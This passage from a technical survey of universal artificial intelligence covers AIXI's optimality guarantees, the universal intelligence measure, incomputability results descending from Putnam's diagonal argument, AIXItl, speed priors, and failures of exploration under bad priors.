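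Hutter saw in 2003 that this prevents the obvious proof that AIXI acts well. To choose as an agent that knows μ would, AIXI needs correct predictions for the actions it rejects as well as those it takes. He showed that AIXI with a bounded horizon learns to choose well in environments where its predictions for rejected actions improve along with the rest, but he conceded that some relevant environments are not like this.

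### No policy does better everywhere

The next result needs no such condition. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment of the class and better in at least one. Hutter, in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, proves that AIXI has this property, and the proof takes only a few lines. The value of a policy π in the mixture is the weighted sum of its values in the separate environments:

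V(π, ξ) = Σ w(ν) · V(π, ν).

AIXI is the policy that maximises the left side. No other policy can do at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in one. Since every weight is above zero, such a policy would have a larger sum than AIXI, which is impossible.

The argument requires only that the weights be positive, so it works equally well for a prior that favours complicated environments. Pareto optimality is also a weak guarantee, since later work showed that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments.

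A refinement uses the sizes of the weights. If a rival does worse than AIXI in just one environment λ, its gain in another environment η is at most w(λ)/w(η) times the loss. In the button example, with a gap of ten bits and 100 steps left, AIXI presses A. A rival that tries B once loses 0.1 if explanation 1 is true and gains 50 if explanation 2 is true. Hutter's bound allows a gain of up to 1,024 × 0.1 = 102.4. With 205 steps left, the gain would be 102.5, which exceeds the limit, and AIXI tries B itself. In general, the gain can be much larger than the loss if the loss is in the simpler environment, but must be smaller if the loss is in the more complicated one.

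### Where some policy can succeed everywhere

Hutter argues that no agent, including AIXI, can eventually do about as well in every environment as an agent that knew μ from the start. In one environment, a first action of 1 leads to a reward of 1 at every step for ever (heaven), and a first action of 0 leads to a reward of 0 at every step for ever (hell). A second environment reverses the two. The agent has no evidence before its first action, and either action leads to hell in one of the two environments. Both environments are very simple, so both are among AIXI's explanations.

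A positive result therefore has to leave some environments out, and Hutter found a neat way to say which. Call a policy self-optimising for a class of environments if, in each of them, its average reward per step approaches the best attainable as the lifetime m grows. His theorem states that if any policy at all is self-optimising for a class, then so is the policy that maximises value in a mixture over that class. (Strictly, it concerns a series of policies, one for each lifetime.)

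The proof compares policies by their shortfall, the gap between what a policy earns and the best attainable. If some rival policy has a shortfall of at most Δ in every environment of the class, its weighted average shortfall is also at most Δ. The mixture policy has the highest weighted average value, so its weighted average shortfall is at most Δ too. No shortfall is negative, and the true environment μ contributes w(μ) times its own shortfall to that average, so the mixture policy's shortfall in μ is at most Δ/w(μ). If Δ per step shrinks to zero, the mixture policy's shortfall per step in μ does too.

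Hutter applies the theorem to ergodic Markov decision processes. In these environments, the next percept depends only on the last percept and the present action, and some policy keeps returning to every state, so the agent can recover from any mistake. A crude policy succeeds in all of them. In a lifetime of m steps, it acts at random for about m^(2/3) steps (10,000 if m is a million), estimates the transition probabilities, and then acts as would be best if those estimates were right. Its average reward per step falls short of the optimum by at most m^(−1/3) times a constant that depends on the environment. Because this policy exists, the mixture policy also succeeds in these environments, though it contains no instruction to act at random.

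The theorem applies to a mixture built for a particular class of environments. AIXI's class contains all computable environments, including the heaven and hell pair, so no policy is self-optimising for it and the theorem does not apply. Hutter's 2012 summary accordingly attributes self-optimisation to "a variant" of AIXI.

Dividing by w(μ) also greatly weakens the bound. If the true environment has a weight of 1/4,096 and the rival's shortfall shrinks as m^(−1/3), the bound for the mixture policy reaches the same figure only with a lifetime 4,096³ (about 69 billion) times as long. For some classes, the number of failures can grow exponentially with the bits needed to identify the environment, whatever the policy. Hutter describes what is in effect a combination lock, in which one of N actions always earns a reward and the others never do. With 1,024 codes, identifying the right one takes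 about ten bits. Every policy leaves some code until last, and if that code is right, the policy fails 1,023 times first. In Solomonoff's setting, if the law takes ten bits to describe, the forecaster's total squared error is less than 3.5. She sees the correct symbol after each guess, whereas the agent at the lock learns only that one more code is wrong.

Whether the agent tries B also depends on how it discounts future rewards. With discounting, Hutter's result for Markov decision processes applies only to agents that look further ahead as they age, which rules out a constant discount factor γ. In the ten-bit version of the buttons, trying B is worthwhile only if γ exceeds about 0.9951, so an agent with γ = 0.99 never tries it, even if it lives for ever. An agent that weights the reward at step k by 1/k² becomes more patient with age. From about step 205, trying B at once is worth more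 than never trying it. The agent waits until about step 410 because, until then, each step of delay reduces the expected loss from the test by more than it reduces the expected gain.

Hutter's main claim in 2003 was nevertheless that he expected AIXI to be universally optimal. He thought it unfair to blame an agent for an eternity in hell after one uninformed choice, and proposed counting that as a single error. He believed that AIXI would learn every relevant problem, with errors counted this way becoming ever rarer, but he had no proof. He also suggested that AIXI might be optimal by construction. Statisticians call the Bayesian solution to a row of slot machines with unknown odds optimal because it maximises expected reward under the chosen prior, and AIXI does the same with a prior over all computable environments.

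### A score that AIXI cannot fail to top

Optimality by construction becomes a measure of intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), where Legg and Hutter start from the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent's score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · V(π, ν),

summed over all computable environments ν whose total reward never exceeds 1. That limit on the total makes a discount factor unnecessary, because the environment itself determines how early and late rewards compare.

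The paper ranks a few agents to show how the score behaves. The chess computer Deep Blue does very well in one complicated environment and badly almost everywhere else, so its score is very low. A program that records which action tended to bring a reward after each observation scores higher, because that much learning is enough to do well in many simple environments. It still misses easy opportunities. In one environment, the agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for a larger one. Over two steps, climbing and sliding gives more than five times the reward of resting twice, so an agent will climb if it looks two steps ahead but not if it considers only the next reward.

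The weights depend on an environment's complexity, not its difficulty. An intricate world that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does is complex but easy. *Universal Intelligence* defends this choice on the grounds that the weights are meant to ensure that agents are, on average, "rewarded for correctly applying Occam's razor". In one of its examples, a man offers you twenty ten-dollar notes one at a time. Each time you say yes, he hands you the note, and each time you say no, he keeps it. By the thirteenth note, yes is the intelligent answer, even if he has secretly decided to shoot anyone who says yes to that one. Someone not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say no and survive by luck, but the score is meant to favour the intelligent answer.

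AIXI has the highest possible score because, with the same environments and weights, Υ is the value of a policy in the mixture ξ, and AIXI is by definition the policy that maximises that value. The score grew out of an ordering of agents that Hutter had built from AIXI's equations. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that the result also depends on using the same universal machine to measure length for both the agent and the score. On a machine that made explanation 2 the shorter one by ten bits, the agent that keeps pressing A would score lower than one that starts with B.

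AIXI's first place is no evidence that preferring simple explanations brings in more reward, because the score and the agent both give simpler environments more weight. As independent support, *Universal Intelligence* states that AIXI reaches optimal performance wherever a general agent can. But the self-optimising theorem shows this only for an agent whose mixture leaves out the environments where no general agent can reach optimal performance.

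### Deriving the weights from four principles

In *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) try to derive these weights from requirements on how an agent behaves, rather than assume them. They start with prediction. The agent must choose a program whose output serves as its forecast, and its reward depends on which program actually generates the data.

The principle of *computability* says that the agent must deliver its forecast as a program. This settles what the alternatives are.

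*Rationality* concerns bets on which program is the true one. If a bet is acceptable, so is any multiple of it, and so is the sum of two acceptable bets. The agent accepts any bet that cannot lose and never refuses one that is sure to win. It must also be willing to take one side or the other of every bet. Sunehag and Hutter prove that such an agent behaves as if it had assigned each program j a number pⱼ ≥ 0, which serves as a probability, and accepted a bet with payoffs rⱼ whenever Σ pⱼrⱼ is positive. The proof assumes that the stakes shrink towards zero along the list of programs, which they acknowledge is somewhat restrictive. Without this assumption, getting ordinary probabilities requires a further axiom.

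*Indifference* fixes the starting values of the pⱼ. Sunehag and Hutter illustrate it with a closed box that holds an apple, an orange or a carrot. If the first digit of a code separates vegetables from fruit and a second separates apples from oranges, someone indifferent between 0 and 1 at each digit gives the carrot a probability of 1/2 and the apple and the orange 1/4 each. If the code instead has one letter for each item, she gives each a probability of 1/3. When the code consists of the programs of a universal machine, indifference at every bit gives a program of n bits a probability of 2⁻ⁿ, and the result is Solomonoff's M.

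Under *time consistency*, an observation that agrees with the agent's choice should not change that choice. Explanations not yet refuted therefore keep their relative weights, which is Bayes' rule for programs that either fit the data or don't.

Sunehag and Hutter reach AIXI by replacing sequences with environments and forecasts with policies. If policy i would earn reward Rᵢⱼ in environment j, which has weight pⱼ, the agent picks the policy with the largest Σⱼ pⱼRᵢⱼ.

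The preference for simplicity comes from indifference, because an agent that is even-handed about each bit will favour programs with fewer bits, although none of the four principles states that short programs are more credible. In the informal version of the indifference principle, the initial choice between programs explicitly depends only on their length and the rewards. The box example shows how much this assumes, since the carrot's probability changed with the code while nobody learned anything about the box. Sunehag and Hutter narrow the choice of code by admitting only universal machines, whose weights are never less than a constant fraction of those from any other computable code. Someone who doubts that the world favours short programs can still ask why indifference should apply to the bits of this machine's programs and not to some other list of possibilities.

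The derivation gives a firmer reason not to rely on a single explanation. Sunehag and Hutter observe that without the rationality principle, an agent could always choose the same program, such as a very short one. Under all four principles, it has to weigh every program that still fits its observations.

### Optimal relative to a prior

In 2003 Hutter wrote of strong arguments that AIXI is "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible". In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter and Legg, state the claim more exactly. No other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments using the universal prior, though AIXI does not earn the highest reward in every environment.

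They add that a more specialised method may do better on a particular set of tasks. AIXI is sure to overtake that method only as the set broadens towards all computable tasks, and only if AIXI has seen the same training data. They also report the objection that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong standard for a system that has to be useful in ours. One could restrict the class of worlds, but that would introduce strong assumptions.

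A milder remedy is to measure program length on a different universal machine. In 2003 Hutter thought that AIXI depended only slightly on the choice of machine, and counted it among the "unimportant details". Genewein and colleagues now say that the choice may matter in practice. A different machine gives the environments different weights. The agent that maximises expected reward under those weights is optimal in the same sense as AIXI, even where the two choose different actions.

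## Incomputability, from Putnam's argument of 1963 to bounded versions of AIXI

No computer can run AIXI, whichever universal machine one chooses, because no algorithm computes the mixture ξ. In 1963, a year before Solomonoff's theory appeared in a journal, the philosopher Hilary Putnam published the argument that explains why. He was criticising the inductive logic of Carnap, Solomonoff's former teacher. In Sterkenburg's reconstruction, Putnam required a universal method of prediction to eventually detect every computable pattern and to be computable itself. He proved that no method can meet both conditions.

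### Putnam's diagonal sequence

Take any forecaster whose predictions come from an algorithm, and build a sequence of bits against her.

1. Work out the probability she gives to a 1 as the first bit. If it is below 1/2, make the first bit a 1. Otherwise make it a 0.
2. Show her that bit, work out the probability she now gives to a 1, and choose the second bit by the same rule.
3. Carry on like this for ever.

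She gives every bit that occurs a probability of at most 1/2, so she never predicts better than a coin toss. Yet the sequence is computable, because a program can run her algorithm, apply the rule and print the result.

Suppose the forecaster uses Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of a 1 at (1s so far + 1) / (bits so far + 2). Her successive probabilities for a 1 are 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2 and so on, and the diagonal sequence is 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. She never detects this simple alternation. A cleverer forecaster would detect it, but she has her own diagonal sequence, which defeats her just as thoroughly.

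After n bits the forecaster has a log loss of at least n, while the program that prints the sequence has a loss of zero. Dominance means that a mixture's loss never exceeds that of any explanation in it by more than a fixed number of bits. So no computable forecaster can dominate all computable explanations. The mixture of all computable probability laws does dominate them, and is therefore not computable. It can't be computed because no algorithm can go through all programs and pick out exactly those that compute a probability law, since some programs never finish calculating.

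Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, apply Putnam's conditions to a forecaster who assigns probabilities to sentences instead of strings of bits. The forecaster's language has to include arithmetic, because scientific hypotheses use mathematics. A framework that Gaifman and Snir proposed in 1982 gives every true sentence of arithmetic a probability of 1. A definition of these probabilities within arithmetic would therefore also define arithmetical truth, which Alfred Tarski proved impossible. Mercier and colleagues try a weaker logic based on what can be proved instead of what is true, which makes the probabilities definable but still not computable.

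### Levin's way out, and why it fails for predictions

Levin's semimeasures seem to escape Putnam's argument, and a similar escape works for ordinary functions. Suppose an algorithm could list all the functions f₁, f₂, f₃, … that some program computes for every whole number. Then g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1 would also be computable, but it would differ from f₁ at 1, from f₂ at 2, and so on. It would therefore be missing from the list, so no algorithm can list them all. The contradiction disappears if the list may include programs that run for ever on some inputs. Then g can be fᵢ for some i, because fᵢ(i) may have no value, in which case g(i) has none either.

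Levin widened the class of probability laws in the same way, by admitting semimeasures. An algorithm can list all the semimeasures that a program can approximate from below, and their mixture M, which dominates them all, is one of them. To approximate M(x), one runs all programs in parallel and adds 2^(−length) for each one that prints x. The running total never falls and tends to M(x).

A forecaster, however, needs the ratio M(x1)/M(x). The numerator and denominator both rise as the calculation goes on, so the estimated ratio can rise or fall, and it may exceed its final value. Suppose the programs found so far contribute 1/8 to M(x1) and 2/8 to M(x), which makes the estimate 1/2. If another 3-bit program then prints x and nothing more, the estimate drops to 1/3. If it prints x followed by a 1, the estimate rises to 2/3.

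Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* that no calculation can supply lower bounds that only rise. They used a sequence from earlier work in which every second bit repeats the bit before it, although M's confidence in the repetitions keeps falling short of certainty. If such bounds existed, one could construct a semimeasure that follows M on the other bits and is certain of the repeated ones. This semimeasure would be on M's own list, but the probability it assigns to the sequence would exceed M's by an ever larger factor, which dominance forbids.

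Sterkenburg has a shorter proof that stays closer to Putnam's. It assumes that rising lower bounds exist and builds a sequence that starts with 1s, calculating in parallel the bounds on the probability of another 1 after one 1, after two, after three and so on. M learns every computable sequence, including the endless run of 1s, so some bound must eventually pass 1/2. The proof puts a 0 at that point, continues with 1s until a bound passes 1/2 again, puts another 0 there, and so on for ever. The resulting sequence is computable, so M should learn it. But M gave a 1 more than half the probability at each of the infinitely many places where a 0 came, so the assumption is false. The proof needs lower bounds because an estimate that could later fall back below 1/2 would not show that M gave a 1 more than half the probability.

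### How far AIXI is from being computable

M's predictions are still limit-computable, a weaker property than being computable. An algorithm can produce a series of guesses that converges to the right value, but nobody can tell how close the current guess is. Leike and Hutter describe this as having an "anytime algorithm", one that can be stopped at any moment for a preliminary answer. An ordinary computer cannot approximate anything at higher levels of what logicians call the arithmetical hierarchy. Those levels need an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions such as whether a given program will ever halt. Leike and Hutter require any ideal model to be at least limit-computable, because an ideal that nobody can approximate is useless in practice.

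In a companion paper, *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) ask whether AIXI meets this requirement. They first adapt Putnam's argument to agents to show that AIXI is not computable on any universal machine. If AIXI were computable, there would be a computable environment that calculates AIXI's next action and gives no reward as long as the agent takes it. Once the agent takes any other action, the environment gives a reward of 1 at every step from then on. AIXI's estimate of its own value is correct in the long run, so in this environment it would tend to zero. But if the environment has a weight of, say, 1/4,096, the value AIXI assigns to deviating is always at least 1/4,096. Once its estimate fell below that, AIXI would have to deviate, which contradicts the assumption that the environment correctly calculates AIXI's actions.

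The table gives the main results of the two papers. "From below" refers to approximations that only rise.

| | Level that suffices | Level ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| M(x) | From below | Computable |
| M's predictions | Limit-computable | From below |
| M without the programs that fall silent | One level above limit-computable | Limit-computable, on some machines |
| Nearly optimal policy in a known computable environment that never ends | Computable | None |
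| AIXI, counting every reward received | One level above limit-computable | Computable |
| Nearly optimal AIXI, counting every reward received | Limit-computable | Computable, on some machines |

One of two reasons AIXI is not limit-computable is that actions can tie. If two actions have exactly the same value, the estimates of their values may overtake each other for ever, and an agent that follows the current leader never settles on a choice. Either action would do, but it is hard to find out that they are tied. Leike and Hutter avoid the problem by asking only for a policy whose value is always within some small ε of the best. They consider this a mild concession, since ε may shrink towards zero over time.

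The other is the chance that the environment ends. Hutter's original definition for an endless life counted only the rewards in histories that continue for ever. Suppose action α pays 1 and then the environment ends, while β pays 0.01 and the environment continues without further rewards. Under the original definition α is worth nothing, so the agent picks β. That is a poor choice for a reward maximiser, and it is also expensive to calculate, since no finite amount of watching shows that a program will go on printing for ever. On some universal machines, even a nearly optimal agent of this kind is not limit-computable. Leike and Hutter therefore count every reward received, whether or not the environment goes on afterwards, and a nearly optimal AIXI becomes limit-computable. (With a fixed last step m, as in Hutter's one-line formula, it is limit-computable under either definition.)

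### Missing probability as ignorance

Counting rewards in this way treats the probability that leaks from a semimeasure as the chance that the agent's life ends. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) say they know of no strong argument that the leak tends to match a chance of death, and they propose treating it as ignorance instead. In the earlier example of three programs, where M gave a 0 and a 1 a probability of 1/3 each, the missing third could then belong to either outcome, so the probability of a 1 lies anywhere between 1/3 and 2/3. The agent values a policy by the worst possible way of filling this gap. The mathematical tool for this is the Choquet integral, which extends expected value to non-additive probabilities.

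If the smallest possible reward is 0, the worst way to fill the gap is with zeros, which gives the same result as death. Otherwise the two readings can lead to different actions. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, with the rewards halved to fit between 0 and 1, a safe action gives a reward of 0.5, and a risky one gives 1 but loses half the remaining probability each time. With γ = 1/2, always playing safe is worth 0.5. Always taking the risk is worth 1/3 if the lost probability means death, but 2/3 if it means ignorance and the smallest possible reward at any step is 0.5. An agent choosing between these two policies would therefore play safe under the death reading and take the risk under the ignorance reading.

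The best attainable value can now be approximated from below, so every estimate is a guaranteed minimum. This holds for many goals, including the usual sum of rewards, provided that no reward is negative and 0 is possible. It doesn't make AIXI's actions any easier to compute, because limit-computable values were already enough for a nearly optimal agent. Wyeth and Hutter also concede that ignorance does not in itself justify assuming the worst. They see the result as useful for proving that AIXI*tl*, the bounded agent Hutter designed alongside AIXI, converges as its limits are raised, depending on the strength of its proof system.

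### AIXI*tl* and its proofs

AIXI*tl* chooses among policies, each a program of at most l bits that runs for at most t steps per action. Each program reads the history and outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will collect. An agent that always followed the program with the highest estimate could be controlled by any program that always outputs the maximum. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter therefore admits only programs with a proof that they never overestimate their value in the mixture ξ.

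Before its first action, AIXI*tl* searches all proofs up to a maximum length and keeps the programs whose estimates of their own value it can verify. Then, for each action, it runs all of these programs for up to t steps on the present history and follows the one with the highest estimate. It is at least as good as any other agent within the same limits if agents are compared by their provable value, which excludes policies that perform well but have no short enough proof.

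A program can avoid overstating its own value by calculating a lower bound that rises with further computation, stopping after t steps, and claiming the result. With more time and longer proofs, such claims can come closer to the true value.

Each action takes on the order of t·2ˡ steps, because there are about 2ˡ programs to run. The initial search through the proofs also takes time exponential in their maximum length. If l is 100 bits, about the length of a dozen typed characters, and t is a million, each action takes about 10³⁶ steps. A machine that performs 10¹⁸ steps per second would need 40 billion years to complete them. Each additional bit of program length doubles the time. The agents that researchers have tested since 2011 rely on approximations that require much less computation.

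The limit l applies to the length of policies, not of explanations. AIXI*tl* does not favour shorter policies within that limit, and Occam's razor enters only through ξ, which defines the value that the programs have to prove. Since AIXI*tl* is computable, there is also an environment that computes each of its actions and gives reward only for a different one. That environment has to simulate the whole agent, so running it takes at least as much computation as running AIXI*tl*.

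### The speed prior

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber took a different route in 2002 and changed the prior. His speed prior gives less weight to a program the longer it runs, and unlike M it is computable. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, study it together with a variant of their own that is easier to write down:

S(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p) / (number of steps p needs to print x), summed over the programs p that print x.

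Doubling a program's running time now lowers its weight as much as adding one bit to its length. Schmidhuber's original version is the same up to a constant factor, except that each bit of length counts twice.

This changes which explanation is simplest. For example, a program of 100 bits might take 2⁵⁰ steps to print a string that a program of 130 bits prints in 2¹⁰ steps. Solomonoff's prior gives the shorter program about a billion times the weight of the longer one. In the variant, the longer program has 1,024 times the weight of the shorter one. In Schmidhuber's original, the shorter program again has more weight, by a factor of roughly a million, because the 30 additional bits count double. Someone who wants to prefer the simplest explanation must therefore also decide how to weigh computation steps against program length, and neither Occam's nor Epicurus's principle specifies how.

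Filan and colleagues prove that both speed priors predict well if the world can be computed in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps needed to compute the first n symbols grows no faster than some fixed power of n. On any such sequence without noise, a forecaster who always picks the likelier next bit makes a number of errors that grows at most like the logarithm of n. The variant also predicts well with noise if a program can estimate the true probabilities in polynomial time to within a constant factor. It was an open question in 2016 whether Schmidhuber's original does too.

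Neither prior is quick to compute. Calculating Schmidhuber's original takes time exponential in the length of the string, and the known method for the variant takes doubly exponential time. Putnam's construction shows that the variant cannot be computed in polynomial time. If a forecaster could do so, her diagonal sequence would also be computable in polynomial time, and she would get every bit of it wrong, although the theorem allows her only about log n errors. A similar proof covers the original. Putnam's trade-off for computable patterns therefore also applies to quickly computable ones, and a forecaster who can learn all of them cannot be quick herself. If the sequence is quick to compute, however, Schmidhuber's original can be calculated along it in polynomial time, while the variant still needs exponential time.

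### An ideal that nobody can follow

Solomonoff did not think it mattered that nobody can use his prior. In 1997 he wrote that it "can serve as a kind of 'gold standard' for induction systems". Leike and Hutter likewise say that AIXI can only be an ideal, and in their work on limit-computability they try to show that one can approach it. Philosophers who study rationality sometimes make a similar defence of norms that no human reasoner could satisfy, arguing that people can still try to come closer to them.

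Sterkenburg doubts that limit-computability makes the ideal attainable. A forecaster has to announce a prediction at some point, so she needs a rule for when to stop improving her guess. If that rule is computable, she is a computable forecaster, and Putnam's argument applies to her. If it is not computable, she cannot follow it. Spending more computing time on each new prediction does not avoid the problem, because a forecaster with a computable timetable is still computable.

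He also finds the word "approximation" nearly meaningless, because any computable method can count as an approximation of Solomonoff's prior. For any such method, one can choose a universal machine and a limit on computation so that only the program implementing that method finishes within the limit. This applies to Laplace's rule and also to a method that always predicts rain.

This objection works against any single method presented as an approximation, but it has less force against a series of methods. Once the machine is fixed, the predictions for any given string must converge to those of one particular prior as the limits rise without end, and most series will not do that. But convergence doesn't show which member of the series is good enough to use now, a point Sterkenburg also presses. Solomonoff's prior was a standard because it could learn every computable pattern, which no member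 of the series can do. The remaining advice is to include as many hypotheses as possible, and he asks, "did we need all this math for that?" He would rather have researchers think hard about the biases their methods inevitably have.

Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, uses the loss of that ability to argue that defenders of Solomonoff's theory cannot give both of their standard replies to critics. The first reply answers the complaint that the prior depends on an arbitrary choice of machine. Defenders say that the priors of any two machines converge to the same predictions as data accumulate (with probability 1 according to either prior, though not on every sequence). The second answers the complaint that nobody can compute the prior. Defenders say that one can approximate it. Neth's reason for rejecting the combination is that the approximations need not converge with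 each other.

The convergence theorem requires each forecaster to give some probability to everything the other considers possible. All Solomonoff priors satisfy this, because each dominates the others. However, a computable forecaster with proper probabilities gives her own diagonal sequence a probability of zero, and another computable forecaster may give it a positive probability. Suppose one forecaster is sure that the bits come from a fair coin, while another splits her probability equally between the fair coin and an endless run of 0s. After ten 0s, the second is 1,024/1,025 sure that only 0s will follow. The first still gives that a probability of zero, and would do so even after a million 0s. As the 0s continue, the two approach complete disagreement, and the second forecaster thought from the start that this had at least an even chance of happening. Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart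 proved in 2018 that if one forecaster rules out something another considers possible, the second must give some probability to such polarisation.

The theorem shows only that two sensible approximations are not guaranteed to stay close, not that they will drift apart. Allowing only approximations that rule out the same things would restore the guarantee. But they would then all rule out some of the same computable sequences in advance, which is the kind of assumption Solomonoff's prior was meant to avoid.

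Neth considers a defender who says that her real prior is Solomonoff's. On her account, the approximations are only a way to work out and report what that prior implies, not her own probabilities. He grants that this would solve the problem if anyone could hold an incomputable prior, but he finds it plausible that a physical agent, human or artificial, can only represent and act on a computable one.

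The dilemma would be much weaker if some universal machines were natural and the rest were not, because the choice of machine would then be less arbitrary and would depend less on convergence to justify it. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) lists formally identifying natural machines as the most important open problem in the field, and probably the hardest. Even a solution would leave some arbitrary choices. As Neth points out, there are different ways to approximate the prior of a single machine, and two forecasters who use the same machine but different approximations may also disagree for ever.

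## Since 2010: a simplicity prior leaves behaviour open

A forecaster loses little by using an unusual universal machine. If every program needs four more bits on her machine than on another, her total log loss is at most four bits higher than it would be with the other machine, however long she predicts. Results since 2010 show that the choice of machine can matter much more to AIXI, although Hutter thought in 2003 that it mattered about as little. A change that adds at most four bits to the forecaster's loss can keep AIXI on a policy that earns 0.11 per step for its whole life, when another action would earn 1.

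### Why a bad prior can survive

Suppose the commuter is convinced, at odds of 1,000 to 1, that the tunnel is jammed nine mornings in ten. The only alternative she considers, which is true, is that it is clear nine mornings in ten. If the radio reports on both roads every day, she will soon correct her mistake. Each report of a clear tunnel shifts the odds by a factor of nine, so four in a row are enough to make her favour the true alternative. A forecaster is always in this position, because she sees the correct symbol after every guess, right or wrong.

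Without the radio, she learns nothing about the tunnel when she takes the bridge. The tunnel gives a reward of 1 when clear and 0 when jammed, and the bridge always gives 0.5. With fewer than 1,000 mornings ahead of her, she keeps taking the bridge, just as AIXI keeps pressing button A when its lifetime is too short to justify trying B. Her predictions come true every day, and her odds on the tunnel stay at 1,000 to 1.

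AIXI uses its prior to calculate exactly how much expected reward such trials would gain or lose. After 2003 it was still unknown whether AIXI makes enough of them to eventually act well in every computable environment.

### AIXI stops exploring

Orseau, in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (2010), proved that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal, meaning that in some computable environments its value never approaches the best attainable value. The result holds for every universal machine, and for any other prior that an agent fixes in advance and updates only by Bayes' rule.

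*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives a short version of the proof. At each step an agent can stay put for a reward of 0.5 or start an excursion, which gives no reward until the agent returns. An excursion that begins at step t lasts long enough that the rewards after it can add at most 1/t to the value, so later excursions are longer. With γ = 0.99, an excursion from step 10,000 takes 917 steps.

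Suppose AIXI kept setting off for ever. Its true value at the start of each excursion would be at most 1/t, which tends to zero. In the long run AIXI estimates the value of its own policy correctly, so its estimates at these moments would tend to zero too. But this environment is deterministic and always predicts correctly, so its weight never drops below its starting value of, say, 1/4,096. That alone makes staying worth at least 0.5/4,096, or 1/8,192, in AIXI's estimate. AIXI never picks an action it values less than an alternative, so the excursions must stop at some step t₀.

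A second environment is identical up to t₀, but from then on the other action gives a reward of 1 at every step. AIXI has the same history as in the first environment, so it keeps choosing the same action and receives 0.5 at every step for ever. Orseau calls this the "good enough" effect.

AIXI made no mistake by its own standard, since the second environment had too little weight to justify exploring again. A better choice of machine might keep AIXI exploring for longer, but for every machine there is some environment in which it stops too early.

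### What any agent can achieve

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, asked whether some other agent could do better. They distinguish two versions of asymptotic optimality. The strong version requires the gap between the agent's value and the best attainable value to shrink to zero in every environment of the class. Under the weak version, the gap only has to shrink to zero on average over time, so the agent may make infinitely many serious mistakes as long as the fraction of time steps they take up shrinks to zero.

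They prove that no policy is strongly optimal for the class of all deterministic computable environments, under any computable discount function. The proof again uses two environments. In the first, the action "up" gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" gives 0. With γ = 0.99, a run of 29 downs reduces the value at the start of the run to about 0.37, so a policy that does well here must stop making such runs after some step T. The second environment is identical until T, but from then on, a run of 29 downs makes every further down give a reward of 1. The policy never makes that run, so its value stays at or below 0.5, although about 0.75 is attainable.

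Lattimore and Hutter define a policy as a fixed rule that gives one action for each history, and their theorem holds only for these deterministic policies. The rule determines T, so someone who knows the rule can build an environment around it. An agent that acts partly at random has no such T. Suppose that it chooses down with probability 1/ln t at each step t. This probability tends to zero, so in the first environment the agent's value tends to 0.5, the best attainable. But the agent is certain to make further runs of 29 downs, because the probabilities 1/(ln t)²⁹ add up to infinity. The wait for the next run may be extremely long. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent In General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent called Inq that is strongly optimal in all computable environments, including noisy ones, provided that it looks only a bounded distance ahead.

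No deterministic, computable policy can achieve even the weak version, by a construction like Putnam's. Some very far-sighted agents can't achieve it either. If the reward at step k has weight 1/(k(k + 1)), then at step 1,000 half of the remaining weight lies beyond step 2,000. The agent may have to explore for a thousand steps to rule out a hidden reward, and at step 1,000,000 for a million steps. This exploration takes up a fixed share of its life, so its average performance never recovers.

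Weak optimality is possible with a constant discount factor, and Lattimore and Hutter prove this by building a crude agent. The agent takes the first environment that fits its history from a list of all deterministic computable environments, and acts as if that one were true. At step t, it also has a 1/t chance of starting a burst of random actions that lasts about ln t steps. These bursts take up only about a hundred of its first million steps. If the list runs from simple environments to complex ones, the agent acts on only the simplest explanation that fits, yet it has a guarantee that AIXI, which weighs every explanation, lacks. Lattimore and Hutter believe that AIXI would gain the same guarantee with a similar exploration component.

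The guarantee applies only to the very long run. No burst is long enough to contain the 29 consecutive downs until the agent has taken more than a trillion steps.

### A machine on which every action ties

AIXI might still do well in simpler classes of environments, such as a row of slot machines or a sequence to predict. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that this depends on the choice of universal machine, and gives two machines on which AIXI fails.

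The first gives what they call the indifference prior. Suppose the agent lives for 20 steps and has two actions, 0 and 1. The machine reads the first 20 bits of every program as a key. If the key's bit for the current step is 1, the machine swaps the agent's action for the other one. It then passes the action, swapped or not, to an ordinary universal machine, which runs the rest of the program.

All keys have equal weight, so whichever action the agent takes, half the weight belongs to programs that receive it as a 0 and half to programs that receive it as a 1. Experience does not help, because the next bit of the key has not affected anything the agent has seen. Every action therefore has the same expected reward at every step, so every policy is optimal and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

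Leike and Hutter regard this machine as unnatural. Every program for it has more bits than the agent's lifetime has steps, and the machine makes the agent indifferent between actions only for that lifetime. An agent that lived for 40 steps would again have reason to prefer some actions to others.

### A machine that predicts hell

Their dogmatic prior does not depend on the length of the agent's life. Choose any computable policy, such as "always take the bridge", and call it the dogma. Let ν be an environment that behaves just as the ordinary mixture ξ predicts while the agent follows the dogma, and gives a reward of 0 for ever once the agent departs from it. The new mixture is

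ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ,

where ε is a small positive number. Since ξ is still part of it, every computable environment keeps a weight above zero, and ξ′ is the mixture of some universal machine.

With ε = 0.1, ν has ten times the weight of ξ. As long as the agent obeys, this ratio never changes, because ν and ξ give the same probability to everything it sees. The agent then compares two values:

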